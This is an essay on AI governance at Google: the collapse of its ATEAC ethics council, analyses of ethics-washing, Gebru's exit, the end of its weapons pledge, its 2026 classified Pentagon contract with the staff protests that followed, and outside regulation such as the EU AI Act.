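Others focused on who was on the council. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at Cal Poly, noted that it had only one philosopher and asked what people would think of an AI law council with one lawyer. Bryson would answer that it wasn't an ethics board. Joy Buolamwini wanted to hear from people the technology had harmed, and called for Google to pay communities to review its products. Both suggestions would probably have produced better advice than ATEAC's, but Google could still have ignored it.

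Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University had little faith in boards. She said they are "nobody's day job" and offer insight at best and cover at worst, so it would be better to empower a company's antagonists. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, had no advice for Google and told people outside it to phone their representatives about regulating AI and lobbying. If the worry is that boards delay regulation, Keyes's answer addresses it most directly. Improving the board could make delay more likely, because a company with an impressive board has a better case for being left alone.

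### How ATEAC was designed

Richardson's demand for specifics is easier to apply with a list of what a company has to decide, which *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) provides. The table fills in five of those choices from Walker's announcement.

| Design choice | What Google announced | What Google left undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | Google named all eight | Who at Google chose them, and by what criteria |
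| What can the board see? | Topics such as face recognition and fairness | Any right to see documents or products, or to question staff |
| Do its decisions bind? | Members would offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work" | Whether Google would reply to advice or explain rejecting it |
| What is published? | A planned report summarising the discussions | Whether the report would include advice that Google turned down |
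| Who can dissolve it? | Members would serve during 2019 | Who could end the council early, and on what grounds |

Schuett and colleagues distinguish external boards, which are separate legal entities with a contract, from internal ones made up of employees. An external board can be more independent, and the contract can make its decisions binding. Employees know the company better and can get information more easily. ATEAC seems to have had neither advantage, since its members were outsiders who depended on Google for information, and Google announced no contract binding it to their decisions.

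For comparison, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, has an annual budget of $20 million. Meta funds it several years in advance through a trust, and the board can overturn the company's content decisions. Schuett and colleagues know of no other ethics board with binding power in practice. Still, a court could not make Meta comply, and the company would at most be liable for breach of contract.

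Bietti argues that this board draws attention to individual posts while Facebook goes on designing its News Feed algorithms as it pleases. If she is right, even a board with a veto can amount to ethics-washing, because the company can give it real power over something small and get credit for restraint in general.

Members of an advisory board can sometimes put pressure on a company by going public or resigning. In June 2022 nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a police equipment company, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. ATEAC's members were outspoken and a report was planned, so they might have embarrassed Google into listening. But publicity and a resignation helped bring down the council before its members could use either against Google.

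The last row of the table therefore matters more than Hao's complaint about the veto. If Google had given ATEAC a veto but kept the right to close it at will, the council could have ended the same way. A fixed term with money set aside would have protected it better than a veto, even if it could only give advice.

### Telling a serious effort from a symbolic one

In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) try to work out how outsiders can judge bodies like ATEAC. They define ethics-washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it. Unlike some definitions, theirs does not require bad intentions, because outsiders can observe only behaviour. They call an ethics office symbolic if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but does not do so, and they argue that an office is not symbolic if and only if it has power.

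Their account of power comes from organisation theory, and an office needs all of the following to some degree:

- It copes with uncertainty that affects the rest of the organisation, such as how the public or regulators will react to a product.
- The organisation can't easily replace it.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other units and that the organisation's main work would quickly suffer if it stopped.

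Biddle and colleagues judge that ATEAC was not central, since Google could have removed it without disrupting anything, and that it did not appear to cope with uncertainty. The first judgement is hard to dispute, because Google did remove it. The second is less certain, because a day spent testing a draft policy on face recognition sounds a lot like coping with uncertainty.

The larger difficulty is with "if and only if". Biddle and colleagues admit that an office might only put up flyers about social responsibility, and that the flyers might lead some researchers to consider effects they would otherwise have missed. That office has no power in the sense above, but it has promoted ethical values a little, so by their own definition it isn't *merely* symbolic. The same is true of an office without power that gives good advice a company happens to take. An office can have some influence without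 power, though power makes its influence more reliable.

Giving an ethics office power doesn't rule out ethics-washing, either. Biddle and colleagues describe offices that have power but still serve as ethics-washing because they are too small for the organisation, give way whenever a deadline approaches, or help to cover up misconduct. They also accept that a company with a powerless office is not necessarily ethics-washing. So the lack of a veto is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove ethics-washing.

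The questions they would have investigators ask a company are more useful in practice. Can the office refuse to approve a project, and has it ever done so? Do other units follow its requirements? How large are its budget and staff, and can its members criticise the company in public? They argue that a company that advertises its ethics owes good-faith answers, and that failing to give them is some reason to believe it is ethics-washing, though other evidence could outweigh this. Google responded to Bryson's criticism by repeating its closing statement, which counts slightly against it under their rule.

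Their paper is a conceptual argument, so it contains no data on how common symbolic offices are and can't establish what firms intend. That would require internal documents or candid interviews, and the answer would probably vary from firm to firm. For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that companies use ethics in considerably different ways.

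If we judge by behaviour, the council's closure is better evidence against Google than its lack of power. Walker had called the council advisory, which it was, so on that point the company's words matched its actions. But he had also promised that outsiders would consider some of Google's hardest problems, and the company withdrew that offer without a definite replacement.

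## Google's principles and outside rules since 2019

Google does not appear to have replaced ATEAC with another outside council. Decisions about its AI stayed with employees and executives, who already had a review process Walker described in December 2018. A responsible innovation team did everyday assessments, senior specialists advised on the technology, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. Google DeepMind, the lab that now builds the company's Gemini models, also has a Responsibility and Safety Council run by its own managers.

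Unlike ATEAC, these groups have members who see products before launch and senior executives who can stop them. But outsiders rarely learn what the groups have refused, and Google can reorganise them whenever it likes. Wired reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Watchdog Team* (2024) that the company had broken up its responsible innovation team after the team's leader left.

### Timnit Gebru's departure

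Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and were already important to Google's business. Hao interviewed her for MIT Technology Review twelve days after she lost her job. Gebru said Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, had told her a week before Thanksgiving to retract the paper. She spent the holiday writing a six-page reply to whatever feedback she could gather, and asked for "further conversation rather than just further orders". Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the authors' names. On 2 December Gebru learned from the people who reported to her that she no longer had a job at Google.

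Google declined to comment on the interview, but Jeff Dean, then the head of Google Research, had already given the company's account in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, leaving no time for the usual two-week review, and that it ignored relevant research. By his account, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone who had reviewed the paper, and Google refused and accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

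Dean's complaint about missing research is a weak reason to withdraw a paper with 128 citations, since authors routinely add references during peer review. The two versions of Gebru's departure are closer than they look. She had offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused her conditions, but she hadn't expected Google to cut off her account at once. Whether she resigned or was fired, managers whose names she didn't know had the authority to stop ethics research on one of the company's main technologies. Bietti worried that employers limit which questions people doing in-house ethics work may pursue, and this is a clearer case of that than anything that happened to ATEAC.

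By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal. Google didn't reinstate her. In February 2021 it also fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Gebru no longer believed that technology companies would regulate themselves. She still thought they should have ethics researchers, but she wanted whistleblower protection for those researchers and more research independent of the industry.

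### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, almost six years after the council collapsed, Google deleted the list in its AI Principles of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, announced the change. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", quoted in The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. They also argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

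Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", saying the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over its military work, disputes this in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). Turner argues that a real principle has to be settled beforehand, because its purpose is to hold even when an exception looks worthwhile.

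Hassabis is partly right. In 2018 that test applied only to technologies likely to cause overall harm, while the pledge on weapons applied regardless of the benefits. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but its principles no longer list any uses it will refuse.

The old list had not kept Google out of all military work. The company won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, while the pledge still stood. But the principles did have some effect, as they were part of the reason Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2018. Nobody outside Google could enforce the list, and the company could delete it without anyone's permission.

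### The drone contest and the classified contract

In early 2026 Google was competing for a $100 million Pentagon prize for technology that would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Google's entry advanced, but on 11 February the company told the government that it was withdrawing, officially because of a lack of "resourcing". The Next Web, citing records reviewed by Bloomberg, reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

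This is the best evidence that Google's internal review can affect the company's decisions. Google gave up a chance at a large prize without being forced to by public protest, since the withdrawal became public only when Bloomberg reported it on 28 April. The records don't show how much the review mattered, because Google could have been both short of engineers and uneasy about the project. If ethics was the reason, Google hid it, which makes it harder to hold the company to the same standard next time.

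The Pentagon was already using Gemini on its unclassified systems, and Google was negotiating to extend this to classified ones. On Monday 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that they included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents. They argued that harmful uses on classified systems could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". According to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026), they also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and create a standing ethics board that included employees to evaluate new ones. Google signed the classified deal at 4 pm the same day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

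The full contract is classified, so its terms are known only through reporting. It allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the US or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The wording leaves it unclear whether the oversight condition also applies to surveillance. If it does, the Pentagon could argue that supervised mass surveillance is acceptable. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) adds that Google reportedly has no right to "control or veto" the government's decisions.

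Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that the contract's "should not" is weaker than "shall not" and "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", in a post quoted in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. He also reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google can't see what the Pentagon asks Gemini or how it uses the answers.

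Google's spokesperson told Reuters that giving the Pentagon access to commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible way to support national security. Walker, who had announced ATEAC seven years earlier, defended the work in a memo to staff on 28 April. He wrote that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to the Financial Times, as quoted in *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). The memo described Google as working "proudly" with the military. But Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) reports that a DeepMind researcher complained to Fortune that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement.

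Walker's argument would be stronger if engagement had won Google better terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Google also relies on internal checks. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice-president, told a staff meeting that the company had a "robust process" for reviewing use cases, according to Telecomlive's *Google sent 'clear message' to employees worried about Pentagon deals*. That process may well have stopped the drone project, which had one obvious purpose, but Google can't weigh the benefits and harms of a use that the Pentagon keeps secret.

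Refusing would have been risky, though, because the US government had in effect penalised a rival AI company for keeping an ethical commitment. Anthropic had insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, according to a later Next Web article, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

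### Turner's account and the October resignations

Turner's essay, published in July, is the most detailed account of the attempt to stop the deal. In February he collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, by then Google's chief scientist. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons, and he later signed a court brief backing Anthropic. According to Turner, no other senior Google executive did so publicly.

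Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for military contracts. It would have required human control over each use of force and barred Google's AI from profiling people who weren't already specific subjects of investigation. A seven-member review body under the chief scientist would have advised on contracts. The body could not have blocked a contract, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would have listed every time executives overruled it. Google would have had to give notice and disclose any unresolved findings before closing the body. ATEAC had none of these protections. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy employees assess the proposal. Turner says they passed him to their staff and then stopped replying, and that Google signed without giving him an answer.

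This is Turner's version alone, and he admits that readers can't check what he says about private conversations. He infers from the lack of binding terms that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean could have pushed hard and lost. Dean left Google in August, and Turner acknowledges that nothing public connects Dean's departure to the contract.

René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, also resigned in June over the company's defence work, TechSpot reported. Two DeepMind employees, researcher Andreas Kirsch and engineer Sofia Liguori, followed in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control how the Pentagon used its AI and "limited visibility" into what it was doing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

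Liguori, who had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, objected to Google's work with Israel as well as with the Pentagon. While on maternity leave, she became increasingly troubled by Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. She told Sam Biddle (2026), for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. Google maintains that what it does for Israel is not aimed at secret or especially sensitive military tasks.

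Google told the BBC that it follows "a consistent process" for reviewing public-sector contracts, which includes compliance with its AI principles. Those principles have been easier to comply with since 2025. Google also said it has channels for employees' concerns and policies against retaliation. This doesn't explain what Google can see and stop after it signs a contract, which was Kirsch's question.

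The resignations did have one result. Liguori's contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, an executive told UK staff in early November that the company would not enforce this clause against former employees. They can now describe what they saw with less fear of a lawsuit, which is useful because so much of the review happens in private.

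### Why the 2026 protest failed

Earlier protests by Google's employees had achieved more. Google let the Maven contract lapse after the 2018 protest, and the 2019 letter helped to end ATEAC. The petition for Gebru did not bring her back, even though more employees signed it than signed the ATEAC letter, so numbers alone don't explain the difference.

The difference probably has more to do with how much Google stood to lose by giving in. ATEAC was an unpaid experiment, so Google lost very little by closing it. Maven was potentially lucrative, but in 2018 companies had not yet seen the Pentagon punish a supplier as it later punished Anthropic. By 2026 OpenAI and xAI had also accepted similar terms, so Google could present its contract as normal.

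Staff were also in a weaker position. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that layoffs had reduced employees' leverage and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. The timing was also much worse, because the Maven protesters had months, while the 2026 letter became public on the day Google signed the deal. A DeepMind researcher said that the letter later reached about a thousand signatures and that many colleagues still didn't know about the deal.

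The New York Times reported in March 2026, in an article Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the 2018 protest. But by November, Google was in talks to protect data for Golden Dome, the planned $185 billion US missile defence system (Stanciuc 2026, *Google is in talks to protect data for Trump's $185bn Golden Dome*).

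In May, some DeepMind workers asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite, hoping to end military use of Google's AI by the US and Israel. Fortune (2026) reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at the lab backed the request, although the lab's full workforce had not voted on it.

### Rules from outside

Larger measures have since joined the city bans and the housing bill that Hao praised in 2019.

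| Measure | State in December 2026 | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville | Apparently still in force | Residents, by suing the city | Court orders, and in some cases damages |
| Federal housing bill | Never became law | Nobody | None |
| EU AI Act: banned uses | In force since February 2025 | National authorities | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
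| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | European Commission, with fines since August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | National authorities, once the duties apply | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines from 31 December 2026 | Nobody | None |
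| Three bills in Congress | Not law | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Would include blocking dangerous models |

The city bans restrict local government, so they never stopped companies from selling face recognition elsewhere. San Francisco had to amend its ban within months because it had accidentally outlawed city-issued iPhones that unlock with a face. The Washington Post reported in *These cities bar facial recognition tech. Police still found ways to access it* (2024) that San Francisco officers had got around the ban by asking other agencies to run at least five searches, none of which produced a match. Five searches in about five years is not many, so the ban probably did restrain the police.

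The housing bill's sponsors reintroduced it after 2019, but Congress never passed it. In 2023 the federal housing department barred local housing authorities from spending one type of safety grant on face recognition, a much narrower restriction than the bill proposed.

The EU AI Act carries the heaviest penalties, with fines for large companies capped at a percentage of their worldwide turnover. It bans social scoring, indiscriminate scraping of photographs to build face databases and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. Companies that make general-purpose models such as Gemini must document them and publish a summary of the data used to train them. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

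The postponed duties cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or identifies people by their faces. Developers will have to check their training data for bias and arrange human oversight. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. But the European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and lawmakers agreed to a delay. Most duties now start in December 2027, and those for regulated products start in August 2028. The face recognition audits that Hao described in 2019 exposed the kind of fault these rules are meant to catch, so the delay is substantial. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could sign a contract like the Pentagon's and largely avoid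 the Act's requirements.

The main federal measure in the United States is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor with access to documents could learn far more than ATEAC was likely to. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and the accord sets no fine for a company that misses the deadline or ignores a bad report.

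*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals in Congress that would go further. All three would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It has one Republican backer, and even if Congress passed it now, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
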